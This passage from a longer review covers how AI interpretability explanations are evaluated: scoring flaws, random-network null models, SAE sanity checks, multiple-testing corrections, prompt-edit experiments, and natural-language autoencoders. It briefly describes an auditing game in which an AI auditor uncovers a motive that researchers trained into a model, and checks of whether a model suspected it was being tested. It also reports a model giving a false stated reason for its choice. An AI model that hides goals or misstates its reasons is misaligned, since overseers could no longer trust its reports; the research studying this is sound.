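Chen applied this rule to 1,001 stored tests of 500 features from GPT-2 small. It reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969. The language models that had read the explanations reached 0.838. (Neuronpedia had not stored the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the software. The rebuilt version also reproduced the stored order of the items in every test, which is good evidence that the marks are right.)

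The rule requires knowing beforehand how many marks the negatives have. Without that number, someone looking at the five items could see that they fall into two groups, but not which group is which. Chen therefore also tried a rule that treats the items with the most marks in each test as the negatives, and it scored 0.905. Chen had thought of this rule after seeing the data, so Chen then fixed it in advance and tested it on 500 new features, where it scored 0.902 and the language models scored 0.844. On 27 tests of a newer model, Google's Gemma 2, the results were too uncertain to show which did better.

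Other tests have similar flaws. The current version of delphi, a widely used scoring program, marks the 25th token in every negative but in only 4.3% of positives. In OpenAI's 2023 data, each file begins with the five texts that activate a neuron most. Predicting 1 for every token in those five texts and 0 everywhere else gives an average correlation of 0.227 over 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations. GPT-4 did not see the order of the texts, so it could not have exploited it.

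### What the language models were doing

Chen found little sign that language models get their scores by counting marks. Neither of the two main scorers was less likely to accept a positive that had as many marks as the negatives. One of them, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, did accept positives less often when the middle token had no mark, which is another clue to how the software built the items.

Chen then rebuilt the tests so that negatives had the same pattern of marks as positives. The counting rule's score fell to 0.499, no better than guessing. The other scorer, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, started at 0.861 in Chen's rerun and changed by only 0.001, so its score evidently did not depend on the marks. The original test could not show this, because a rule could score above 0.861 without any explanation.

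A more direct check is to shuffle the explanations, so that the scorer gets one written for a different feature. A scorer that relies on explanations should then do badly. Chen tried this with Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text. On detection, where there are no marks to count, Jev scored 0.803 with the real explanations and 0.504 with shuffled ones.

The way researchers cut the texts can also help a scorer in simulation. Neuronpedia's stored texts for GPT-2 small are usually 17 tokens long, and 91.3% of the positives have their highest activation on the middle token. Always predicting the middle token gives an average correlation of 0.732. Chen therefore cut new windows of 64 tokens from ordinary web text, with the highest activation at a random position. Across 49 features, Jev's predictions on these windows had an average correlation with the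 real activations of 0.331 when it received the real explanations and 0.013 when it received shuffled ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, the averages were 0.194 and 0.019.

These results are good evidence that the explanations contain information about when the features are active. A correlation of 0.331 is modest, though, and the test did not measure what the features do to the model's output. Jev's earlier average on Neuronpedia's stored texts was higher, at 0.478. Most of that difference seems to come from text length. In a controlled comparison, Jev scored 0.084 higher on texts of 17 tokens than on texts of 64, and centering the highest activation made almost no difference.

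### A rule for reporting scores

Chen proposes that researchers report every score beside an explanation-free baseline, the best score that a rule can reach on the same items without the explanation or the words of the text. A score then counts as evidence about the explanation only if

score with the real explanation > best explanation-free score ≥ score with a shuffled explanation

Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing tests fail the first part, because 0.838 is below 0.969. Jev's simulations on natural windows pass both parts. The best rule that always predicts the same position scored 0.015 on those windows, far below 0.331 and slightly above 0.013. Chen also compared Jev with a harder standard, a predictor given each window's true average activation. This predictor scored 0.166, and Jev's lead over it was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

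The result depends on which explanation-free rules the researchers think of. Nobody had reported the counting rule before, and a set of items that passes may still contain an unnoticed clue. The comparison with shuffled explanations avoids this weakness because only the explanation changes. Chen also recommends removing the known clues by cutting texts at random positions and giving negatives the same pattern of marks as positives.

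### Whether published rankings are wrong

Researchers often use these scores to decide which of two autoencoders has features that are easier to explain. A flaw that raised every score equally would not change these comparisons. Chen tested whether the clues had reordered the 49 features by comparing how Jev's scores ranked them on the stored texts and on the natural windows. The two rankings were fairly similar, with a rank correlation of 0.732, and the test did not show that the clues had changed the order.

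Chen notes that this does not prove the rankings are right. To check the test itself, Chen planted a clue in the texts for half of the features, and the test detected no harm in any of 200 trials. The planted clue raised the scores but hardly changed the order, so it is still unknown whether the test would detect a real reordering.

Other findings give reason to be cautious about small differences in scores. According to Chen, *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) found that scoring settings affect scores more than the autoencoder's design does, and that fuzzing is the least stable of the scores.

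Chen could examine only one published comparison closely. Paulo and colleagues had reported median fuzzing scores of 0.76 for a large autoencoder and 0.73 for a smaller one trained on the same model. The counting rule did better on the smaller one, so a scorer that followed the marks would have narrowed the gap instead of creating it. When Chen rescored the pair with Llama 3.1 70B, the larger autoencoder scored 0.025 lower than the smaller one with the original marks and 0.021 lower with the corrected ones. Both differences were small enough to be chance.

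## Interpretable features found in untrained networks

Chen's test with shuffled explanations showed that an explanation can contain real information about when a feature is active, but not that the network had learned the feature. Biologists who faced a similar gap in ENCODE's results put random DNA into cells. The equivalent for a neural network is much easier to make, because anyone can copy the network and replace its weights with random numbers. Explanations of these random networks often score about as well as explanations of trained ones.

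### What a sparse autoencoder does

The features in these experiments come from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, as BERT's neuron 221 did. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, with each concept assigned a direction (a particular mix of neurons) and only a few directions in use at a time. An SAE is an attempt to recover these directions from the network's activations.

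Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the standard version. It turns a layer's activations, a list of numbers x, into a list of feature strengths z, and then turns z into a reconstruction x̂:

z = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of the matrix D is one feature's direction, with a length of 1, so the second line multiplies every direction by its strength and adds up the results. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to minimize

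loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

The first part is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on the total strength of the features, and λ sets its size.

Suppose x is (3, 4) and the SAE has three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can reconstruct x exactly with 3 of the first direction and 4 of the second, or with 5 of the third. The strengths add up to 7 in the first case and 5 in the second, so the penalty favors using the single feature. The loss doesn't measure whether a feature is meaningful. Researchers hope that the directions that give the shortest descriptions are also the concepts the network uses.

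### Explanations of networks with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether explanation scores depend on training. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They trained SAEs on five versions of each model:

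- the ordinary trained model

- a copy in which random numbers replaced all the weights, with the same average and spread as the originals

- a similar copy that kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token at the input

- the model at step 0, before any training

- a noise control, which was the trained model with a fresh random input for every token, so that the same word never looked the same twice

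Meta's Llama 3.1 70B wrote explanations for 100 features sampled from each SAE and scored them by fuzzing, where a model judges whether marked words fit an explanation. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. The random versions did relatively badly in the smallest models, and an earlier study of one-layer models had also found a clear difference between trained and random networks. The scores therefore give some information about training, but less in larger models.

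The noise control also makes it unlikely that the scorer relied on the number of marked words, the clue that Chen found in fuzzing tests. A scorer using that clue would probably have done well on the noise control too.

Some of the explanations are pure just-so stories. In a fully random copy of the largest model, one feature was active on "Stark". Its top texts mentioned Starkville in Mississippi, a company named Stark Raving Solutions, and the Marvel character Tony Stark. The explainer wrote that the feature represented "individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something". At step 0, another feature was active on "trainers", and its explanation began with "Nouns denoting people who train others", although one of its three top texts was about running shoes.

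### What a random network preserves

Other explanations of random networks were partly right. For example, one step-0 feature was active on "papers", and its explanation named that word, then added a story about academic and legal documents. A random network can have a feature for "papers" because the word always enters the network as the same list of numbers, and random layers do not destroy this regularity.

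Heap and colleagues illustrate this with a simple case. Suppose the input is x = Dz, where z records which few features are present and D contains their directions. A random layer that multiplies x by a matrix W produces

Wx = W(Dz) = (WD)z

The directions change from D to WD, but z stays the same, so an SAE may still be able to recover it. In toy experiments, random layers also seemed to make their inputs sparser. The paper leaves open which effect matters more in the Pythia models.

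The explanation "active on the word *papers*" can therefore be faithful to a random network, but its high score does not show that the network has learned anything.

Trained networks do contain features that random ones seem to lack. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread grew with depth, while in random models most features stayed tied to one or a few tokens. One feature in layer 20 of the largest trained model responded to parts of surnames such as Dunham and Jolie, and its explanation scored 0.90 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The noise control also had a wide spread, so spread alone does not show abstraction. But only the trained models had features that were both widely spread and well explained, a difference that an average explanation score hides.

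Karvonen and colleagues found other measures that separate trained networks from random ones. They compared Pythia 1B before and after training, using simple classifiers that read a network's activations to identify things such as a text's language or a person's profession. Using raw activations, without an SAE, these classifiers were right 94% of the time on the trained network and 84% on the random one. SAEs trained on the trained network also did much better when a classifier could use only a few features, but their explanation scores were only slightly higher. One other measure favored the random network, but the researchers warn that comparing its values across models is misleading.

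The 84% is also evidence that a classifier can learn a lot from which words are in a text, even when the network that processed them is untrained.

### Autoencoders with frozen parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model trained and randomized parts of the SAE instead. One baseline had random feature directions that never changed during training (a frozen decoder). Another had a frozen encoder, so random numbers largely determined which texts activated each feature. In a third, the "soft-frozen" decoder, the directions could move, but only while their cosine similarity to their random starting points stayed at 0.8 or more. The headline results, for Google's Gemma 2 2B, were close:

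| Measure | Fully trained SAE | Frozen baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Recognizing a concept from one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing facts | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The editing test swaps features between two cities, such as Paris and Tokyo. A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language of Paris.

No single baseline matched the trained SAE on every measure. The 0.69 score comes from a frozen decoder and the 0.73 from a soft-frozen one. Fully frozen decoders scored only about 0.56 on editing. With a frozen encoder, about 30% of the features had explanation scores above 0.7. In tests on several layers and models, trained SAEs were significantly better at recognizing concepts in 21 of 30 comparisons and at editing in 20 of 30. Training the SAE therefore helps, though less than its users might expect.

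The soft-frozen baseline is also less random than it sounds. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction r is almost perpendicular to any particular true feature f. The mix 0.8r + 0.6f satisfies the limit and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 to f, so an SAE can learn a good deal within the limit. Korznikov and colleagues also tried a limit of 0.95, which caps the similarity to f at about 0.31. Editing fell to 0.68 and concept recognition to 0.64, where guessing gives 0.50. These weaker results are better evidence for their argument than the 0.73.

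All of these SAEs were applied to a trained network, where even random directions can pick out meaningful groups of sentences, as Bolukbasi and colleagues found in BERT. A frozen SAE is therefore a null model for what the SAE learned, but testing what the language model learned calls for a null model like Heap and colleagues' random networks.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations with 100 dimensions, built from 3,200 known directions with about 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE the correct number of features and sparsity. When some directions were much more common than others, as concepts are in real text, the SAEs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data, but three of the four designs found only 7–9% of the true directions, nearly all of them very common ones. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features active for each input,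 found 43%.

When all the directions were equally common, TopK found 99.9% of them, while the closely related BatchTopK found 3 out of 3,200. Good reconstruction therefore does not guarantee that an SAE has found the right features, though some SAEs do find them. On Gemma's real activations, frozen versions of TopK came close to the trained version, which suggests that TopK's success on artificial data may not carry over. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs themselves.

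### The dead salmon

Brain researchers had a similar problem earlier. In 2009, Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions (*Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*). A common analysis found a cluster of active points in the salmon's brain cavity and another in its spine.

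A typical scan has about 130,000 points, and the analysis tested each one separately at a threshold of 0.001. If there were no real activity, about 130 points would pass by chance. The clusters vanished when Bennett and colleagues corrected for the number of tests. Every major software package offered such a correction, but only 74% of the relevant 2008 papers in the journal *NeuroImage* had used one.

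*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends null models of this kind for neural networks too. Correcting for the number of tests got rid of the salmon's brain activity, but it would not get rid of the explanations of random Pythia models, which scored well above chance. The paper therefore distinguishes four kinds of failure:

- **Estimation error:** the result depends on the sample, the random seed or the number of tests, as it did with the salmon.

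- **Misspecification:** even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly.

- **Non-identifiability:** several incompatible explanations fit equally well.

- **Mismatch between measure and claim:** a researcher measures one thing and makes a claim about another. Someone who takes a high explanation score as proof that a network learned a concept makes this mistake.

The paper treats non-identifiability as the deepest problem and gives two main sources for it. One is *underspecification*, where many explanations fit the same observations, as rudeness and lateness both fitted the shop's refund log. Allowing only simple explanations leaves fewer candidates but may exclude the right one. The other source is *overdetermination*, where the network contains several mechanisms that could each produce the behavior alone.

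In the paper's example of overdetermination, two parts of a network, A and B, both copy an input that is 0 or 1. The output is 1 if either part is 1, so it always equals the input. A researcher who switches off B finds that the output still equals the input and concludes that A alone produces the output. Another switches off A and concludes that B alone does. Choosing the simpler explanation doesn't help, since each involves only one part, but more interventions do. If A alone produced the output, forcing A to 0 in the intact network would make the output 0. Instead, the output still equals the input because of B. Likewise, forcing B to 0 changes nothing because of A. Only the explanation that includes both parts predicts the results of all these interventions.

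### A p-value from random networks

To compare a trained network with random ones, a researcher chooses a score, runs the same analysis on B randomized networks, and counts the number k that score at least as high as the real one. The p-value is

p = (1 + k) ÷ (1 + B)

If 3 of 99 randomized networks score at least as high as the real one, p is (3 + 1) ÷ (99 + 1), or 0.04. Both counts include the real network because, if training made no difference, it would be one of 100 similar networks. It would be equally likely to have any rank, so it would be among the top four 4% of the time. Without the added ones, a network that scored higher than all 99 others would get a p-value of zero, which no finite number of comparisons can justify.

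*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this test to BERT. At every layer, classifiers that read BERT's activations could tell positive film reviews from negative ones far better than guessing, but not significantly better than classifiers that read the activations of 100 random versions of BERT. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random versions. The other layers can still contain grammatical information, because much of it is already available from the words themselves and is preserved by random layers.

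The choice of what to randomize determines what the test can show, as it did with shuffled genomes:

| What the researcher randomizes | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|
| All the weights | Whether the result needs any training |
| All the weights except the embeddings | Whether it needs more than trained embeddings |
| One block of layers | Whether it depends on that block |
| The orientation of the activations | Whether it depends on individual neurons |
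| The labels on the data | Whether the method finds a pattern in anything |

The paper tested whether a small Pythia model represents where places are. A linear regression on the embeddings of place names alone explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. Adding random layers lowered this to about 38%, while adding the trained layers raised it slightly. A researcher who compared the trained model only with guessing would have credited the layers with the whole result, although most of it came from the embeddings.

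An explanation that scores higher on a trained network than on random networks may still be wrong. If a trained network had a feature for "Stark", the story about authority might score well for that feature too. Researchers would also have to compare the story with a simpler explanation, such as "the letters *Stark*", which predicts the same activations without mentioning authority.

### Ten thousand explanations

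Language models can generate an explanation for every feature of an SAE, which makes the multiple-comparisons problem from the dead salmon study much larger. If researchers test 10,000 false explanations at the 0.05 level, about 500 will pass by chance. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. This keeps the chance of accepting even one false explanation to at most 5%, but it also rejects many true ones.

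The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, one of the corrections that Bennett and colleagues used, limits the false discovery rate instead. This is the share of accepted results that are false, on average. The researcher sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one at rank k with k × 0.05 ÷ m. The procedure accepts every result up to the last rank at which the p-value is within its limit. Here is an invented example with ten explanations:

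| Rank | p-value | Limit | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.017 | 0.015 | No |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.020 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.025 | No |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.030 | No |
| 7–10 | 0.2 or more | 0.035–0.050 | No |

The last "yes" is at rank 4, so the procedure accepts the first four explanations, including the one at rank 3. Six would pass without correction, and the Bonferroni correction would accept two. The basic guarantee assumes that the tests are independent or related in certain benign ways. Researchers need to check this assumption for features that tend to be active together.

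The correction also determines how many random networks a test needs. With 99 of them, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01. Among 10,000 explanations, the limit reaches 0.01 only at rank 2,000, so the procedure will accept either at least 2,000 explanations or none. Accepting just one would require a p-value of 0.000005, which takes 199,999 random networks. Pooling the scores of the thousands of features in each random network, and comparing every real explanation with the pool, requires fewer networks, although features from the same network are not independent.

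*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) uses a different method, Model-X knockoffs, to limit the false discovery rate among SAE features. The method gives each feature an artificial decoy that has the same correlations with the other features but adds no information about the outcome. A feature counts as a discovery only if it clearly does better than its decoy.

### Testing one hypothesis many times

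A related problem arises when a language model keeps testing the same hypothesis until something works. With enough attempts, a false hypothesis will probably pass, as one of the shop engineers' ten false stories probably would. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, built a system named POPPER, after the philosopher Karl Popper, that allows repeated testing without raising the error rate. It works in rounds:

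1. A language model proposes a measurable consequence of the hypothesis and a way to test it. Another check rejects tests that seem irrelevant.

2. A second agent carries out the test, usually by writing code to analyze existing data, and reports a p-value.

3. The system converts the p-value into an e-value, a number that averages at most 1 if there is no effect. One formula for this is e = 1 ÷ (2√p).

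4. It multiplies the e-values together and accepts the hypothesis if the product reaches 20, for an error rate of 5%. Otherwise it continues until it runs out of rounds.

The e-values work like winnings in a fair game. A gambler who starts with one dollar and always bets everything has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 dollars, no matter how they choose when to stop. So POPPER can stop as soon as the product of the e-values is large enough.

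The researchers give the example "Gene ZAP70 regulates the production of Interleukin-2", a protein that immune cells use as a signal. The running totals match the formula above if the failed test counts as p = 1:

| Test | p-value | e-value | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the gene's protein and the Interleukin-2 pathway interact physically? | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Is the gene's activity correlated with that of pathway genes across tissues? | 0.0088 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
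| Do variants that affect the gene's activity also affect the pathway? | Test failed | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Do rare mutations in the gene go with related immune traits? | 0.00047 | 23.1 | 30.8 |

The first test found nothing and the third could not be completed, and both reduced the total. An explainer that reported only its best result would have left them out. Huang, Jin and colleagues tried POPPER in six fields and report that it kept false acceptances under control. It did about as well as nine biostatisticians and computational biologists, in a tenth of the time.

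The 5% limit applies to each hypothesis separately, so someone who runs POPPER on 10,000 false hypotheses could accept 500 of them. The guarantee also requires the agents to choose each test without information about how its data will turn out, which is hard to ensure if the language model was trained on papers about the same data.

More basically, every effect the system tests for must be absent if the hypothesis is false. The correlation in the second round may violate this. ZAP70 and Interleukin-2 are both active in T cells, a type of immune cell, so tissues with many T cells could show high activity of both even if neither gene affected the other. The small p-value would then be correct, but the system would count it as evidence for regulation when it only reflected differences in the number of T cells between tissues. POPPER's relevance check is supposed to catch such tests, but it depends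 on a language model's judgment of whether a test bears on the hypothesis.

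## Explaining a model's odd answers by editing the prompt

POPPER could mistake a correlation for regulation because it relied on existing data, in which nobody had changed the gene. People who study a language model can usually do better, because they can change the supposed cause and run the model again. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated such experiments with a system called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits). They judge explanations by **counterfactual simulatability**, or how much an explanation helps someone predict what the model would do with a changed input.

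### From an odd answer to an explanation

CHIVE works in four steps:

1. **Sample.** The target model answers each prompt 30 times. Most of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

2. **Screen.** An investigator model, usually Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, reads the answers and flags unexpected behavior. It also writes a yes-or-no question that defines the behavior for the rest of the investigation, so it cannot later redefine the behavior to suit its explanation.

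3. **Investigate.** The investigator thinks of possible causes and tests them with 5 to 15 edits to the prompt. The target answers each edited prompt 30 times, and another model applies the yes-or-no question to every answer.

4. **Verify.** A judge that took no part in the investigation scores how well the experiments support the explanation. The judge is usually Opus 4.6 again, so it may share the investigator's blind spots.

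In one case, a user asked Google's Gemma 3 27B to explain an animation script. The script contained a function, randomNum(max, min), that multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by "max", rounds down and adds "min", so randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma said 2 to 9, and it made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 answers.

Several stories would fit. The long script might have distracted Gemma, or it might have been too polite to point out a badly written function. The names "max" and "min" might also have misled it, since "max" is not the maximum. The investigator tried these edits, among others:

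| Change to the prompt | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Rename the parameters "a" and "b" | 3% |
| Rename only "max" | 17% |
| Rename only "min" | 7% |
| Rename them "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Remove the rest of the script | 93% |
| Add a comment saying what the parameters do | 73% |
| Ask Gemma to find bugs | 43% |

The error persisted without the script, so the script didn't cause it. The names clearly mattered. Renaming them "a" and "b" probably didn't help just by making familiar code look unfamiliar, because "upper" and "lower" are unfamiliar too, and Gemma still got more than half of those answers wrong.

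The investigator's report is less convincing when it lists politeness as a refuted explanation, because asking for bugs halved the error rate. The request may only have made Gemma check its arithmetic, but the experiment cannot show that. Karvonen and colleagues expect many of CHIVE's written explanations to be partly wrong or incomplete, so they treat only the measured effects of the edits as ground truth.

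### What one edit can show

Suppose the shop's chatbot refuses a rude refund request in 24 of 30 runs, and a polite version of it in 6 of 30. The refusal rate falls from 0.8 to 0.2, a drop of 0.6. The standard error, which is the typical error from sampling only 30 answers to each version, is

√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 30 + 0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 30) ≈ 0.10

The 95% interval for the drop is about 0.4 to 0.8, so chance is not a credible explanation. Smaller changes are harder to interpret. If the chatbot refused half of all requests and the edit had no effect, two batches of 30 answers would still differ by more than 15 percentage points about a quarter of the time. Karvonen and colleagues therefore count an edit as changing the behavior only if the rate moves by at least 50 points, and as having no effect if it moves by at most 15. They leave out edits that fall in between, which would include the request for bugs.

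The standard error doesn't account for mistakes in the design of the edit. A polite rewrite might also be shorter, or leave out a threat to sue, and sampling more answers would not show which of these changes mattered. Karvonen and colleagues first excluded cases with only a vague cause, such as a story whose heroine changed from Sarah to Anna after almost any rewording. They then had a language model flag edits that changed several things at once, and had an agent repeat each edit from a written description to see whether the effect returned. Each of these two checks removed about a tenth of the claims. For Gemma, 1,294 of 4,433 claims remained, though including the rest did not change the main results.

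An edit that has no effect can also mislead if the behavior has more than one sufficient cause. When rudeness and lateness are each enough to cause a refusal, the engineers have to change both to see a difference.

Even a well-controlled edit to the prompt doesn't show how the model produced its answer. The report on Gemma attributes the error to an expectation that "overrides my own mathematical reasoning". The experiments support the claim about names, but they did not include any test of the model's internals to show whether anything was overridden. Karvonen and colleagues limit their own claims to behavior.

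### Three tools that read activations

Some researchers try to explain a model's behavior from its activations instead of rerunning it. Karvonen and colleagues tested whether three such tools would help someone predict the results of CHIVE's edits. The first was a sparse autoencoder with a written label for each feature. The second was an *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The third was a *natural-language autoencoder* (NLA), which writes a free-form description of an activation.

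A predictor model read a conversation and a claim that a particular edit would change the behavior, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. The false claims were plausible, because the investigator had thought them worth testing. Some predictors could also consult one of the tools up to five times. None could rerun the target, since that would have given them the answer. The scores for Gemma show how often a predictor would rate a random true claim above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing:

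| Information available | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two tools made Gemini's predictions worse. The tools also did not help with a second target model or when Opus could consult them more often.

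The predictors made some use of the tools. In one case, Gemma recommended building a chatbot with a model that cannot generate text. The NLA's descriptions gave no sign that Gemma distinguished models that can generate text from those that cannot, so the predictor correctly concluded that reminding Gemma what a chatbot does would not help.

In another case, a user asked what goals people on the streaming site Twitch set, without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up the goals of "xqc", a famous streamer. Gemma had copied the name from elsewhere in the prompt, where it was the default value for a different tool. When the investigator replaced that default, the behavior disappeared. The NLA had described Gemma as thinking of examples of famous streamers, which sounds plausible. The predictor had slightly favored the copying explanation until it read the NLA's description.

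The tools' descriptions usually covered both the edited part of the prompt and the behavior, but almost never stated that one caused the other. A judge found an explicit causal statement in the NLA's descriptions for only 3 of 479 true claims. Weaker hints appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but they added almost nothing to what a predictor could work out from the transcript. The NLA also made Opus more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones.

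### Identifying a state without explaining it

The way researchers train an NLA may help explain why its descriptions so rarely mention causes. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, begin with two copies of the model they want to study. They train one copy, the verbalizer, to turn an activation into text, and the other, the reconstructor, to turn the text back into an activation. The closer the result is to the original, the higher the verbalizer's reward. They report the fraction of variance explained:

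FVE = 1 − (mean squared error of the reconstruction) ÷ (mean squared error of always guessing the average activation)

On three Claude models, the NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8. This objective does not require the text to be true or even readable. The text stays readable because the researchers first train the verbalizer on ordinary summaries, then penalize it for drifting from that style.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the reward therefore favors the wrong thing. Suppose a description says that an activation occurs with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The words alone may be enough for the reconstructor to identify the activation, in which case deleting the remark about bad news would not lower the score. Replacing it with a false remark, such as that the model is estimating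 the reader's social class, would affect the score only to the extent that the new wording changed the reconstruction.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims from descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims did more damage than deleting false ones, which seems to favor the NLA. But deleting false claims related to the text also did more damage than deleting unrelated false ones, which suggests to Šekrst and Geld that the reconstructor rewards closeness to the text rather than truth. All the deleted claims were about the text the model had read, so the test did not cover claims about what the model was doing.

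A better test is to change a description and see whether the model's behavior changes with it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, ending in "grab it". The NLA's description suggested that Claude already planned to end the next line with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference to Claude's own activation. This steered Claude away from "rabbit" about half the time, most often to "mouse" or "house".

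Šekrst and Geld accept such experiments as evidence, but they object to using the reconstruction score as a substitute, and they want untested parts of a description to be labeled as untested. They are right about the score, which resembles the neuron scores that measure when a neuron is active but not what it does. However, their argument does not show how often the descriptions are wrong, and the mouse experiment is a reason to think that some are right.

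### Why researchers still use the tools

The tools have done better when the cause of a behavior is missing from the transcript. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a game in which an AI auditor had to discover a motive that researchers had trained into a model. Without access to the training data, auditors with NLAs succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for auditors with other tools. A trained-in motive can show up in the activations as a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt, whereas the causes CHIVE finds are mostly in the prompt, where any predictor can read them.

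In a blog post with the same title as their paper, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) give other reasons for keeping the tools. Most of CHIVE's behaviors are simple mistakes or odd choices, and more sophisticated conduct may leave clearer traces. Anthropic also uses the tools to investigate what a model believed, such as whether it suspected a test, and no other method provides evidence about such internal states. But the researchers concede that claims about beliefs often imply something about what the model would otherwise have done. They would treat causal claims based on the tools as only "suggestive evidence" until the tools do better on tests like theirs. They also note that most of Anthropic's published case studies lack a comparison with someone who only read the transcript, so it is hard to tell how much the tools added.

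Another common defense of the tools is that they help suggest hypotheses. Karvonen and colleagues tested this by describing four behaviors from the NLA paper to two older Claude models, without mentioning the causes the NLA had helped find. Both models named each cause within their first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. Plausible hypotheses are evidently easy to come up with, and it is harder to find out which one is right.

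Better NLAs may not solve this. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, gave NLAs activations from more layers and earlier parts of the text, and briefly rewarded them for accurate claims. Results improved on most of their tests. NLAs could also reveal information that Qwen3-8B, a small model, was bad at reporting, such as the native language of an essay's author.

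Performance did not improve on one test of whether the NLA's descriptions reveal what caused a model's answer. Qwen3-8B saw 30 exam questions with the right option marked, then one with a wrong option marked. When it answered the last question incorrectly, a judge had to decide from the NLA's description whether the mark had caused the error. The researchers checked this by removing the mark and asking the question again. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done under other conditions. If so, finding out requires running the model under those conditions.

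### Asking the model itself

Asking a model for its reasons is the simplest way to get an explanation, but CHIVE found cases where those reasons were just-so stories. When asked to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write about them, Qwen3-8B picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 answers. Its stated reasoning was that the show had been a big hit. The show was also first on the list, and when CHIVE moved it to the end, Qwen picked it in only 4 of 30 answers. A random choice of two shows would include it about as often, so there is little sign that its fame mattered.

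A model can also explain an answer by describing a change to the input that would have changed the answer. Suppose it predicts that a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 has a high risk of heart disease, and explains that it would have predicted a low risk at 110. A doctor can test this by starting a new conversation and asking about the same man with a pressure of 110. If the answer is still "high", the explanation was false. If the model had given 80 as the changed pressure when 110 was low enough, the explanation would be true but less useful.

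In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on three small prediction tasks. In one, the models used only a person's age and education to predict whether that person earned more than $50,000. The researchers asked for a prediction for all 1,920 combinations, so they knew exactly where each model's prediction changed. Then they asked the models what would have to be different for the prediction to change.

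When the researchers asked for any change, 97% of the changes the models proposed on this task worked, averaged across models. When they asked for the smallest change that would work, only 36% worked. Across all three tasks, the models found the exact smallest change 3% of the time when not asked for it and 15% when asked. Many of the changes that worked were trivial. When asked what would make it predict a high house price, OpenAI's o3 chose the biggest house allowed, with the most rooms and floors, in 46% of cases.

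For one model, 91% of the changes that had failed still failed under all 50 rewordings of the question, so unstable answers do not explain the failures. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, but the stronger ones did not do clearly better. Mayne and colleagues point out that ordinary training never rewards a model for predicting its own behavior.

An explanation could still help people without stating an exact boundary. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested this with 28 volunteers. They saw a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted the model's answer to a related question, first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it. The explanation raised their accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, and their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

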